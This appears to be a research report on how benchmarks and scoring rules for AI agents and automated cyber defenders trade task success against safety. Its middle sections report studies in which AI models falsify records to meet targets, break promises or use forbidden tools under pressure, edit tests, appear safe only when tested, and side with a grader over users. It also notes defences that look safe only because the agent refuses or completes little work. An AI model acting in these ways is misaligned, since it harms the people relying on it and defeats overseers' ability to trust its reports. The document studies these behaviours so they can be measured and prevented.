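A leaderboard that showed only success without attack would rank the unprotected agent third, ahead of eight of the ten defences, though it ranks last by attack rate. Adding success under attack wouldn't change its position much, because it ranks third there too. Most attacks on this model fail even without a defence, so success under attack depends more on how a defence affects ordinary work than on the attacks it stops.

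These results come from single runs of 57 tasks. PromptGuard's lead over the unprotected agent is only four tasks and Progent's deficit is two, but PIGuard's deficit of 17 is too large to dismiss. Ma and colleagues explain that filters like PIGuard remove harmless text the agent needs along with the malicious instructions.

None of the three measures records the extra tokens that a defence uses, so a defence that passed every document through a second large model would appear to use no more tokens than one that added a sentence to the instructions. On a leaderboard that also listed cost, the agent with the second model would fall further behind the unprotected agent.

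Whether a defence is worthwhile for the owner depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do, as with patching. Suppose 1% of tasks contain a malicious instruction. For every 100 tasks, an agent using Progent completes about 3.5 fewer and avoids about 0.07 hijackings. Progent is therefore worth using if one hijacking does more harm than about 49 completed tasks do good. For PIGuard, the threshold is more than 800 tasks. Progent could well be justified for an agent that can empty a bank account, but PIGuard would be hard to justify because Reminder does better in every column. A leaderboard based on success without attack does not count the hijackings a defence prevents.

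How much a defence reduces ordinary task success also varies a lot with the tasks. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended work, Progent cut GPT-4o-mini's success rate without attacks from 46.7% to 6.7%, while ROPE cut it only to 43.3%. In *CT0* (2026), one guard reduced successful attacks from 16 out of 64 to 4, but also reduced completed ordinary tasks from 23 out of 32 to 13. With another guard in the same experiment, only 2 attacks succeeded and 22 tasks were completed, so strong protection doesn't have to prevent much ordinary work.

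Some of the measured drop in task success comes from the benchmark. CaMeL has to write a program to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it, but AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include what the output looks like. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that adding this documentation is necessary for reasonable success and is a modest, one-time job. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that in a bill-paying task, the attacker's text replaces the contents of the bill, so even an agent that ignores the attack can't find out what to pay.

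### Benchmarks that fail unsafe successes

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score called completion under policy, which gives an agent credit for a task only if it completes the task and breaks none of the rules attached to it. The current version has 375 tasks on business websites and 3,057 rules, such as asking the user before deleting a customer's record. An agent that skips a required question gets no credit for that task, so asking is no longer wasted effort under this score.

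| Agent | Completed | Completed under policy | Share of completions that obeyed every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | 59% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |
| Average | 24.3% | 15.0% | 62% |

About 38% of completed tasks broke at least one rule. The agents' ranking stayed the same, but the gap between first and last fell from about 21 points to 10. Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while raw completion hardly changed. All three agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current agents may behave quite differently.

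The simulated user in ST-WebAgentBench approves every request, and the benchmark compares the agent's message with a template. It therefore tests whether the agent asked, but can't show whether the answer would have prevented harm. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) ties confirmation more closely to risk by changing the environment of an ordinary task so that a previously low-risk action has serious consequences. It then tests whether the agent completed the task and whether it asked for confirmation first.

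A benchmark that requires safety checks also has to allow enough steps for them. If the 15-step task required all four checks but kept its step limit, every agent would fail, either by running out of steps or by skipping a required check.

Liu and colleagues use a milder rule in RealCLI. An agent's joint score is its success rate multiplied by a score for how well it works with the user, and the best agent reached 37.6%. Safety is one of five equal parts of the user score, so an agent that failed every safety scenario but was perfect on the other four parts would keep 80% of its success rate. If ignoring safety raised its success rate by more than a quarter, for example from 40% to 51%, its joint score would go up. Completion under policy doesn't allow this trade, because one violation cancels the credit for that task.

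Several coding benchmarks now test function and security together. According to *MACGen* (2026), CWEval runs ordinary tests and then tests that try to trigger a particular weakness, while BaxBench has models build the server side of a whole application and then attacks it with exploits written by experts. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) classifies code as incorrect, correct but vulnerable, correct but suspicious, or correct and secure, whereas a test of function alone would pass all but the first.

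### Why overhead should still count

Many questions agents ask are useless. In *PersonaCUABench*, only 24% of 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to the requirements. A benchmark that rewarded every question would encourage more useless ones. Cao and colleagues argue that long exchanges make users more likely to give up on an agent, yet τ-bench scores a success after 20 turns the same as one after three.

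A user who has to approve everything may also stop reading the requests, which would make the important ones less effective. In everyday use, though, agents more often ask too few questions than too many. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that confirmation is very rare in existing agents and that most carry out whole tasks on their own.

Unless a benchmark penalizes lost work, refusal can look like safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack rate of zero in the trials where it could put off payments, partly because it did less. One guard in the *CT0* experiment blocked every attack, but the agent completed only 18 of 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard. Ma and colleagues cite a clearer case. CaMeL would rank first on AgentDyn by attack rate alone, with a rate of zero for every model tested, but it completed no tasks because nobody had written the detailed policies it needs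 there.

WebVoyager's results show a milder form of the same pattern. It broke rules in the smallest share of its completed tasks, but Levy and colleagues attribute this to the agent rarely getting far enough for the rules to apply. It still ranks last on completion under policy, because unfinished tasks earn no credit even when they are harmless.

Asking can also make an agent less safe. Ma and colleagues cite research in which agents became much easier to hijack when pushed into seeking clarification. In their own results, with no defence, fixed attacks hijacked GPT-5.4-mini in 1.6% of cases when the user had spelled out the whole task, but in 25% when the user had told it to do whatever a web page or file said. Asking for confirmation before following instructions from a page or file would therefore probably prevent far more harm than asking before a fully specified request.

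Agents can already tell some of these situations apart. On tasks that involve taking an action, the agents in PersonaCUABench asked a question in 78% of runs when the user wanted to review first, and in 16% when the user had told them to go ahead. A benchmark could make the same distinction and penalize questions only when the user has said to go ahead.

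## Do agents drop safeguards when speed or completion is scored?

Agents given a target often break explicit safety rules, but it is unclear from the published experiments how much of this the target causes. There is also evidence, mostly from one training run, that training on a score can make a model more responsive to whatever it thinks the score rewards. It is still an inference that an agent would give up its own restrictions to save time.

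### Three separate claims

Three claims are easy to confuse, and each needs different evidence:

- A score rewards skipping safeguards. A calculation from the scoring rule is enough to show this, as with the step limits of agent benchmarks. It can be true even if no agent ever responds to the score.
- Training on the score teaches a model to skip safeguards. To show this, researchers would train copies of one model on the same tasks, with and without a penalty for the time that safeguards take, and then count the safeguards each copy uses. The network-defence simulations came close, but the one repair penalty they varied on its own was too small to tell us much.
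- A deployed agent that is told of a target skips safeguards by itself. Researchers would give one agent the same task and tools with and without the target, and count the rules it breaks.

A model could cut corners under a deadline because it has read about people doing so, even if nobody trained it on deadlines. A model could also learn in training to skip checks and then skip them even when no one has mentioned a target. Evidence that deadlines make models cut corners therefore doesn't establish that training teaches them to skip checks, or vice versa.

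### How training could remove a check

Suppose a model skips its safety checks in a share $p$ of training runs. Runs without checks earn an average reward of $R_{\text{skip}}$, and runs with checks earn $R_{\text{check}}$. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each update shifts the log-odds of skipping, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, in proportion to

$$p(1-p)(R_{\text{skip}} - R_{\text{check}}).$$

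Training makes an agent skip checks more often whenever skipping earns more reward on average. In the earlier example, where four checks take the agent past a 15-step limit, skipping earns 0.95 more, so training would strongly favour it. With a 16-step limit and a test that detects wrongly deleted folders, skipping earns 0.05 less, so training would slowly make the agent more likely to run the checks.

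The factor $p(1-p)$ means training has little effect on behaviour the model rarely tries. If a model skips its checks in 1% of runs, the effect is about 25 times weaker than if it skipped them in half.

A model could lose its checks without thinking about its score, simply because runs without them scored better. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-hacking, which is taking unintended actions that earn a high reward, from reward-seeking, which is working out what would earn a high reward and then doing it. A model that considers cheating on a test but behaves because it expects a grader to notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

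Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a more general mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. It measures the training pressures that cause this spread, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, reward-seeking can dominate even if it starts out rare, as long as training is varied enough.

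Suppose half of the training environments reward running a safeguard check and half penalise it. A model that always runs the check, or never runs it, does well in half of them, but a model that works out which behaviour each grader rewards can do well in all of them.

These theories are about training in general, and neither measures safeguards. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* provides experimental evidence about related shortcuts. In four controlled environments, language models learned to appear safe only in test-like situations, to overstate their confidence in their answers, to copy text that automatic measures favoured, or to alter a score they had access to. Ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved as the shortcut spread, so a developer who watched only performance would have missed it.

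Training can also make models more careful. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training didn't cover, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

### Whose side did o3 take?

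A reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intent behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told them apart by making the grader's preferences conflict with the developers' intent. They used four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which focused on capability and included no safety training.

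The researchers then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy might learn that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones, while another learned the reverse. If both copies then used the marks they had learned the grader preferred, they were following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents described what people and graders wanted but not how any model behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

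The conflicts involved three matters of coding style and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Over 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided with the grader more strongly against each of the other three. The model's behavior changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, which suggests it hadn't just become more deferential to authority. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

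Another test is closer to self-restriction. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader favored.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
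|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

This doesn't show that training made o3 break more promises. Before seeing any of the documents, the late version already broke its promise at about the 87% rate in the table, and the early version broke its promise well over 40% of the time. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient in general. The clearer change is in how much the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader.

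The late version was also better than the other at keeping its promise when it thought the grader wanted honesty. Counting safeguards in the score might therefore work well on such a model, but only while the model believed the grader could see whether it had used them.

All of this comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the effect with versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after similar training, and didn't find it. This is a reason to doubt that the effect is universal, but it isn't decisive. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their method many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model might only mean the method needs adjusting.

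They did find a similar pattern in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to edit the tests meant to check their code. On short programming tasks, the altered gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The altered Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

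### Agents with a target to meet

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with a rule. In one, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in its database qualify. Minimax-M2.7 decided, without evidence, that the other 25 patients' records contained data entry errors, and rewrote their lab results so they passed screening.

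Each scenario comes in two versions. In one, the agent receives an order to meet the target, and in the other it only learns that something valuable depends on doing so. The researchers ran 12 models on both versions, and a panel of four language models judged whether each agent had intentionally broken a rule.

The agents committed violations in 298 of 950 valid runs, or 31%. Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations, while Grok 4.20 had them in 62.8% of its runs. The pooled rate across all models was 34% with the direct order and 29% without it.

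Li and colleagues conclude from the softer version that pressure alone can override a model's safety constraints. Their comparison can't establish that, because both versions contain a target. Only a version with no target could show how many records the agents would have falsified anyway.

The rates also varied widely between similar scenarios. Agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when they checked experimental data for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when they did nearly the same job for a grant renewal. An average over 40 scenarios is therefore a poor guide to how often a particular company's agent would misbehave.

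### A comparison without pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) did include runs without pressure. In each of its 979 scenarios, the agent has a safe tool and a harmful one, and is told that either would complete the task. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and explain what damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, which the agent learns it did not cause.

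In the runs with pressure, the agent receives up to 12 increasingly urgent messages. Depending on the run, these concern deadlines, money, scarce resources, threats to replace the agent, offers of more influence, or weaker oversight. The agent has up to 12 turns after each message. It fails the scenario if it uses the harmful tool even once.

Averaged over 12 models, the failure rate was 18.6% without pressure and 46.9% with it. But an agent under pressure also had far more opportunities to fail, since it went through as many as 13 stages (one before the messages began and one after each message) instead of one. If an agent's chance of failing without pressure is $p$, and it faced that same chance independently at each stage, it would fail overall with probability

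$$1-(1-p)^{13}.$$

| Model | Failed without pressure | Failed with pressure | Expected from 13 stages without pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 37.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 99.8% |

By this calculation, Gemini 2.0 Flash is the only one of the 12 models that failed more often than repetition alone would predict. But the calculation probably overestimates the failures due to repetition, because it treats the stages as independent, and an agent that has refused once in a scenario will probably refuse again. Pressure may therefore still have had an effect on the other models, but the rise from 18.6% to 46.9% can't be used to measure it. A fairer comparison would replace the urgent messages with 12 neutral ones asking the agent to carry on.

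Other results do suggest pressure mattered. Many failures came immediately after a pressure message (over 90% for some models), and agents often cited the pressure when they explained their choice. But some of these failures might also have occurred after a neutral reminder.

The PropensityBench scenarios also differ from most availability penalties in that an agent that obeyed the rules could never finish its task, whereas an agent that asks for confirmation or verifies a change usually finishes a little later. Agents may be much less willing to break a rule to save a few steps than to finish a task they otherwise couldn't.

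### Mistakes, mixed instructions and suspicion

Failure to understand the rules can't explain most of these results. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool, the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, models that later judged their own runs recognised 247 of the 298 violations as unethical. This second finding is weaker evidence, since a model asked to look for misconduct may notice things it overlooked while working.

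Poor judgement seems to play a part. Giving the harmful tool an innocent name raised the average failure rate in PropensityBench from 46.9% to 64.2%, although the warning about its consequences stayed the same. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Some agents apparently reacted more to alarming words than to the harm described. Such an agent might readily switch off a safeguard if the setting had a name like "fast mode".

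Carelessness is also hard to separate from intent. In Li and colleagues' experiment, Llama 4 Maverick intentionally broke rules in 16.2% of its runs, compared with 21.2% for GPT-5.5. But Llama's average severity score was more than twice GPT-5.5's, so it had many more failures that the judges attributed to negligence or scored as minor. An owner is equally exposed whether an agent skips a check by mistake or on purpose, although the remedy is different.

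Instructions can also conflict. An agent that reads "we must ensure" might think the user has overridden the earlier rules. Li and colleagues' paired scenarios, with one version using a direct order and the other softer wording, allow a rough test. Agents broke a rule in at least one version of 189 pairs: in both versions of 109, only under the direct order in 50, and only under the softer wording in 30. The direct order was therefore necessary for a violation in at most about a quarter of these pairs.

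The hardest explanation to rule out is that the model suspects it is being tested. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the given scenario. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real work, which would make the measured rates too low. It may also treat the scenario as a puzzle and conclude that the forbidden tool is the intended solution, especially when the other tool never works, which would make the rates too high.

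This was one reason Højmark and colleagues changed models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user.

### Do newer models do better?

Some agents drop safeguards when speed or completion is scored. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules in 80 runs, so a target doesn't always make an agent misbehave. But the runs covered only 40 scenarios, so the result is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 9% of scenarios.

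Li and colleagues found no general improvement, though, when they compared models from nine product families with their 2025 predecessors. The violation rate fell in five families and rose in four, and the average rose only slightly, from 31.5% to 32.8%. Most of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. The two exceptions were increases, from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 and from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. However, the average severity score, which covers all runs and not only those with violations, fell clearly for the newer Gemini, GLM and MiniMax models.

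All the models in PropensityBench date from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released several stronger models since. These rates are therefore a poor guide to what current models would do.

### Do agents keep their own restrictions?

None of these experiments let an agent choose narrower permissions, keep logging on or verify its work while penalizing it for the time this took. Yang and colleagues let agents choose between narrow and broad tools but did not penalize delay. In the promise test, o3 gave up a restriction to finish its task, but a supervisor had imposed the restriction and the tool did more than save time. The link between availability penalties and self-restriction in language-model agents is therefore an inference from the scoring arithmetic and these related results.

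The experiments could understate or overstate how readily agents would skip optional safeguards. Agents that break explicit prohibitions would presumably drop optional precautions more easily, since no rule forbids it. But the experiments put agents under extreme pressure or made the task impossible to complete honestly, and a penalty of a few points for using a slower tool might not affect their behavior at all.

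A direct test wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could reuse Yang and colleagues' 544 tasks and make each narrow tool take two steps longer than the broad one. They would tell one group of agents that extra steps lower the score and the other that steps don't count. If the penalty raised needless use of broad tools from 10% to 20%, about 200 tasks per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. To find out how training affects tool choice, they could train copies of one model under each scoring rule, then run the same tasks without mentioning a score.

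## Which scoring rules charge for downtime without rewarding neglect?

The most promising rule keeps the penalty for downtime and adds a steady penalty for each day that a known flaw stays open, scaled to the risk of an attack. Every rule tried so far can be gamed, though, and most change only one part of the patching threshold:

$$q^* = \frac{dv + (N-d)sv}{NL}.$$

In the earlier worked example, a patch loses 69 points over 100 periods and a breach loses 50, so patching raises the score once the chance of a breach exceeds 1.4% per period. A breach would actually lose the owner 500 points, so the owner should patch once the chance exceeds 0.14%. A good scoring rule lowers the 1.4% threshold to 0.14%, but not much lower.

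### Raise the penalty for a breach

The simplest change is a larger scored loss, $L$. In the 2016 final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a fully available service earned 200 points in a normal round and 100 in a round when a rival exploited it. If an exploited round had earned nothing, an unpatched service would have expected $200(R-X)$ points, where $R$ is the number of rounds left and $X$ the number of exploited ones. A patch would then have paid when

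$$X > 1 + s(R-1),$$

which is half the real threshold. With 21 rounds left, a patch that lost 5% of the availability score would have had to prevent more than two exploited rounds instead of four. The iCTF contest already penalises exploitation and downtime equally.

The change would have made patching much more attractive in 2016. Perfect patches on all 82 services would have gained about 35,400 points over doing nothing, compared with 9,500 under the actual rules. But a patch on any of the 62 services that nobody exploited would still have lost 200 points. Waiting for an attack before patching would still have been the better policy, because it would have saved 12,400 points in downtime and lost about 8,000 to early breaches.

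Scorers can also correct for breaches they miss. If they detect half of all breaches and each does 500 points of harm, they can deduct 1,000 points for each one they detect. However, a defender that keeps its own logs could avoid that deduction by failing to record a breach, so someone else has to detect breaches.

Too large a penalty for breaches encourages shutdowns. When no patch exists, the defender in the example does better by switching the service off once $qL$ exceeds $v$. With a scored loss of 500, that threshold is a 2% chance of breach per period, which is also the owner's break-even point. Raising the scored loss to 5,000 lowers the threshold to 0.2%, so the defender would cut off legitimate users at a much smaller risk.

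### Run known attacks against every service

In the 2016 final, the organisers could have run their own attacks, as they had in the qualifier, so that every unpatched flaw lost points whether or not a rival found it. An idle machine would then have scored 142,200 points instead of about 258,500, and any patch that caused no slowdown would have raised the machine's final score if at least three rounds remained.

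Known attacks would also have tested repairs that rivals' attacks did not test. Price and colleagues describe a team that planted an easily found flaw in most of its replacement programs. Opponents could exploit the flaw on the computers that teams commonly used for analysis but could not reach it on the contest's hardware, and several wasted attacks on it. The decoy protected the team's score whether or not the team had repaired the original flaw.

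A defender can game this rule by blocking the test attack without fixing the flaw. It might reject the attack's exact input, or rearrange the program in memory so that the attack fails. Scorers therefore need several versions of each attack, some secret, and may have to adapt them to each patched program. Companies that use this method can attack a copy of the service so that a crash doesn't affect customers.

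The rule also treats every known flaw as certain to be attacked. Suppose the real chance of a breach is 0.05% per period. Over 100 periods, the owner's expected loss without the patch is 25 points, but patching would lose 69 points of service, so it isn't worthwhile.

A scorer can avoid this by using the test only to establish that the flaw is open, then deducting the expected harm. For a flaw with a 1% chance of a 500-point breach, it would deduct 5 points in every period the flaw is open. The average penalty still equals the owner's average loss, but it no longer depends on luck. Even a defender that learns from a few short episodes would receive the penalty in every one.

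### Charge for time exposed to a known flaw

If a defender loses $e$ points for each period a known flaw stays open, its patching threshold falls by $e/L$. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.62 points per period lowers the threshold from 1.4% to 0.14%, the owner's threshold. A penalty of 0.69 or more makes the defender patch every flaw, even one that nobody will attack. A flat penalty therefore has to be set precisely, and one that varies with risk is safer.

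Official patch deadlines apply a crude version of this idea. In June 2026, CISA (2026), the US government's cyber defence agency, issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer low-risk ones. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, contrasts this with patching by severity score. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists the four questions that set the deadline:

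- Is the vulnerable system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

*美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) lists the deadlines as 3 days, 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade. An exploited flaw on a public system gets the three-day deadline if attackers can automate the attack or gain total control. Weekends count. CISA previously set most deadlines for exploited flaws at 14 to 21 days. Tenable, a security company, says agencies must also do forensic triage, a quick check for signs of a break-in, for the most dangerous flaws.

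Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timelines. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for government use, has set the same date for its matching rules. Some agency deadlines are already short. On Tuesday 27 October, Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026) reported that agencies had until Thursday to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use, because hackers were exploiting them.

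A deadline affects a defender's score only if missing it has a consequence. SecurityWeek points out that CISA's earlier rule on exploited flaws required agencies to report their progress but didn't penalise those that were late. Even an enforced deadline gives no credit for patching on the first day instead of the third, although attackers may already be exploiting the flaw. A penalty for each day the flaw stays unpatched would give a better score to the defender who patches sooner.

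Agencies can also meet the deadline without patching, since they may disable the vulnerable system or take it off the internet instead of fixing it (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). Disconnection is sensible when no patch exists, a case CISA's guidance doesn't address, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. But a defender scored only on deadlines could meet all of them by disconnecting everything, so the score still needs a penalty for downtime.

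A defender could also avoid the penalty by not looking for flaws. CISA limits this by directing agencies to use its own network scanning and automated reporting.

Short deadlines leave little time to find out whether a patch is bad. At the 2002 rates for faulty patches, a patch has a 16% chance of an undiscovered fault on day 3 and about a 10% chance on day 14. The extra risk of patching early is worth taking for a flaw under active attack, but not for every flaw.

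### Allow some downtime for maintenance

A scorer can exempt planned maintenance from the downtime penalty, which removes $dv$ from the threshold. In the worked example, the loss from patching falls from 69 points to 49, and the threshold falls from 1.4% to about 1%. The slowdown still lowers the score, so the exemption does little to encourage protections that permanently reduce speed.

With one free replacement per service in the 2016 final, Mechanical Phish would have recovered roughly 12,400 points, about as much as it lost overall by defending.

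Allowing unlimited maintenance without penalty would encourage constant restarts, as unpenalized repair did in the Yawning Titan simulator. If a company exempts maintenance from downtime penalties, its staff may also start describing ordinary outages as maintenance.

A fixed allowance for security restarts limits the abuse. A service with a monthly error budget of 43 minutes might get another 20 minutes for these restarts, with any further downtime counted against the budget. The team shouldn't be able to use the extra minutes for feature launches, because security restarts would then compete with launches for them. Unlike an exemption from a release freeze, the allowance covers the downtime a restart causes.

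### Cap the penalty for disruption

Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *BlueSTAR*, limit how much a defender can lose by disrupting the network it protects. Their defender combines fixed rules for clear signs of attack with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for ambiguous ones. They tested it on real computers connected to industrial equipment, and scored it at each moment by

$$R = P \times M \times (1 - 0.2D).$$

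$P$ falls as the attacker gains access, $M$ falls as the attacker damages critical assets, and $D$ measures needless disruption from 0 to 1. $R$ is 1 only when all three factors are at their best. The final score is the average of $R$ over the match.

Only isolating a machine (weight 1) and restarting one (weight 0.3) add to $D$, and both count for more on machines close to critical assets. The published formula divides by the total weight of the machines the defender disrupted, which would make one needless isolation as bad as isolating everything. The formula also limits $D$ to 1, which would be unnecessary with that divisor, so the intended divisor is probably the total weight of all machines in the network.

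On that reading, a defender that isolates every healthy machine loses at most 20% of its score. An attacker who gains administrator rights over the whole network through a system of moderate importance reduces $P$ to about 0.43. If isolating every machine would prevent such an attack, isolation raises the expected score once the chance of the attack exceeds about 35%. An owner whose staff couldn't work during the isolation would probably want much stronger evidence first.

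The metric also omits some kinds of disruption. It deducts nothing for blocking an account or for isolating a machine that the attacker already controls, even if customers depend on that machine. In one scenario, BlueSTAR blocked network logins for the main administrator account, which would also have locked out any real administrator who used it. BlueSTAR averaged 0.426 in that scenario, against 0.379 for the fixed rules alone.

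Boboila and colleagues varied the 20% coefficient by a fifth in each direction, and the scores barely changed. This doesn't show that 20% is the right value, because the defenders in those runs caused almost no disruption that the metric counts.

A separate trial shows the danger more clearly. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini raw security logs and recorded its orders without carrying them out. Of its 469 orders, 18 had the right target and 313 would have isolated the defender's own machine. When the same model received a short summary of suspicious activity instead, it issued four orders, all correct. Giving the model better information prevented far more overreaction than a larger penalty could have.

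A cap on the availability penalty changes the incentive to patch only when a patch is very disruptive, so it does nothing to encourage the less disruptive patches that owners want most. The patch in the worked example loses 6.9% of the service's points, so a 20% cap has no effect on it. In the 2016 final, a patch that halved availability could never raise the score. With a 20% cap and 21 rounds left, the same patch would have raised the score if it prevented exploitation in at least nine of those rounds.

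### Replace the weighted sum with a limit

Constrained reinforcement learning trains a program to maximise one quantity while keeping another within a limit. For a defender, the goal might be to minimise breaches while losing no more than 10% of normal service:

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le c.$$

Here $\pi$ is the defender's policy, $J_R$ its expected reward for security, $J_C$ the expected loss of service and $c$ the limit. A common training method maximises

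$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - c),$$

and raises $\lambda$ whenever the defender exceeds the limit. When the defender is within the limit, $\lambda$ falls, though never below zero. The method is still a weighted sum, but the weight adjusts during training until the defender meets the limit.

While lost service stays within the limit, it doesn't affect the score, so the defender has no reason to skip a patch. In the worked example, the defender would install the patch at any chance of attack above zero if the limit were 10%, but would never install it if the limit were 5%. A badly chosen limit can therefore cause needless patching or complete neglect.

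Some agent benchmarks apply a stricter version to safety rules, giving an agent no credit for a task if it breaks even one rule. Limits on averages are easier to game. A defender can meet a 1% limit on average downtime by staying up for 99 episodes and being down for all of the hundredth.

Sometimes no action satisfies every limit. Suppose a defender must keep a service up 99.9% of the time and must not leave an exploited flaw open for more than three days. If no patch exists, the defender has to either leave the flaw open too long or disconnect the service and miss the uptime target. In training, the weights on both limits would keep growing until the original goal hardly mattered. The defender's choice would then depend on which weight grew faster, which may reflect only the units used to measure each limit.

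When its limits conflict, a defender that rules out every forbidden action would have none left. If its default is then to do nothing, the flaw stays open. Owners therefore need to decide in advance which limit the defender may break, or when it should call a person. For the most dangerous flaws, CISA's directive accepts disconnection when an agency can't patch in time.

### Change a trained defender's priorities

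*Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to adjust a defender's priorities without retraining it. The version of the CAGE 2 simulator used in the paper has an authentication server, a database and a public-facing server. The ordinary reward left these out, so the defender trained on it protected them no better than one that only watched the network.

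The researchers then built a second policy that favours actions protecting confidentiality, integrity or availability, whichever the operator chooses. The defender picks its action from a mixture of the two:

$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{trained}} + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{priority}}.$$

A fixed $\alpha$ of 0.5 weights them equally throughout. In the adaptive version, $\alpha$ is 0 until the defender sees that an attacker has hit one of the priority servers, then 1 until the server is safe.

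The table shows results with availability as the priority. Damage is a weighted measure of successful attacks on the priority servers. Larger networks had longer episodes, so rewards aren't comparable between network sizes.

| Defender | Reward, 16 machines | Damage, 16 machines | Reward, 46 machines | Damage, 46 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only watches | −3,199 | 0.61 | −8,343 | 0.56 |
| Trained on the ordinary reward | −588 | 0.61 | −2,102 | 0.59 |
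| Fixed half-and-half mixture | −1,947 | 0.15 | −11,627 | 0.14 |
| Adaptive switching | −1,842 | 0.08 | −11,206 | 0.08 |
| Retrained with a large bonus for protecting the servers | −1,146 | 0.01 | −2,974 | 0.48 |

Retraining worked best on the small network but mostly failed on the larger one. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too rare or too diluted for the defender to learn from. On the larger network, adaptive switching still protected the priority servers but earned a lower ordinary reward than a defender that did nothing, evidently because protecting a few servers left the rest of the network badly exposed.

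Adaptive switching also starts too late to prevent the first hit, and the defender doesn't notice that hit until the next turn. With adaptive switching, the defender chose actions that served the priority in about 52% of turns, almost the same as with the fixed mixture. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest switching on early signs of compromise instead.

The experiment's measure of availability counts damage by attackers, not downtime from the defender's own repairs. Restoring a compromised server counts in the defender's favour, although it interrupts service for a turn. The method can therefore redirect a defender towards neglected machines, but the experiment doesn't test whether it would make a defender accept downtime to fix a flaw before attackers exploit it.

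### Make hardening cheaper

Owners can also make patching less disruptive. Live patching corrects a program while it runs, usually by redirecting calls from a faulty function to a fixed one. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has supported this since 2015. The technique suits small fixes better than changes to how a program stores its data. A restart can bring the flaw back if the copy on disk is still unpatched.

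In the worked example, live patching removes the two offline periods, which lowers the defender's threshold from 1.4% to 1% and the owner's from 0.14% to 0.1%. The defender's threshold is still ten times the owner's. The defender and the owner would agree completely only if the patch also caused no slowdown.

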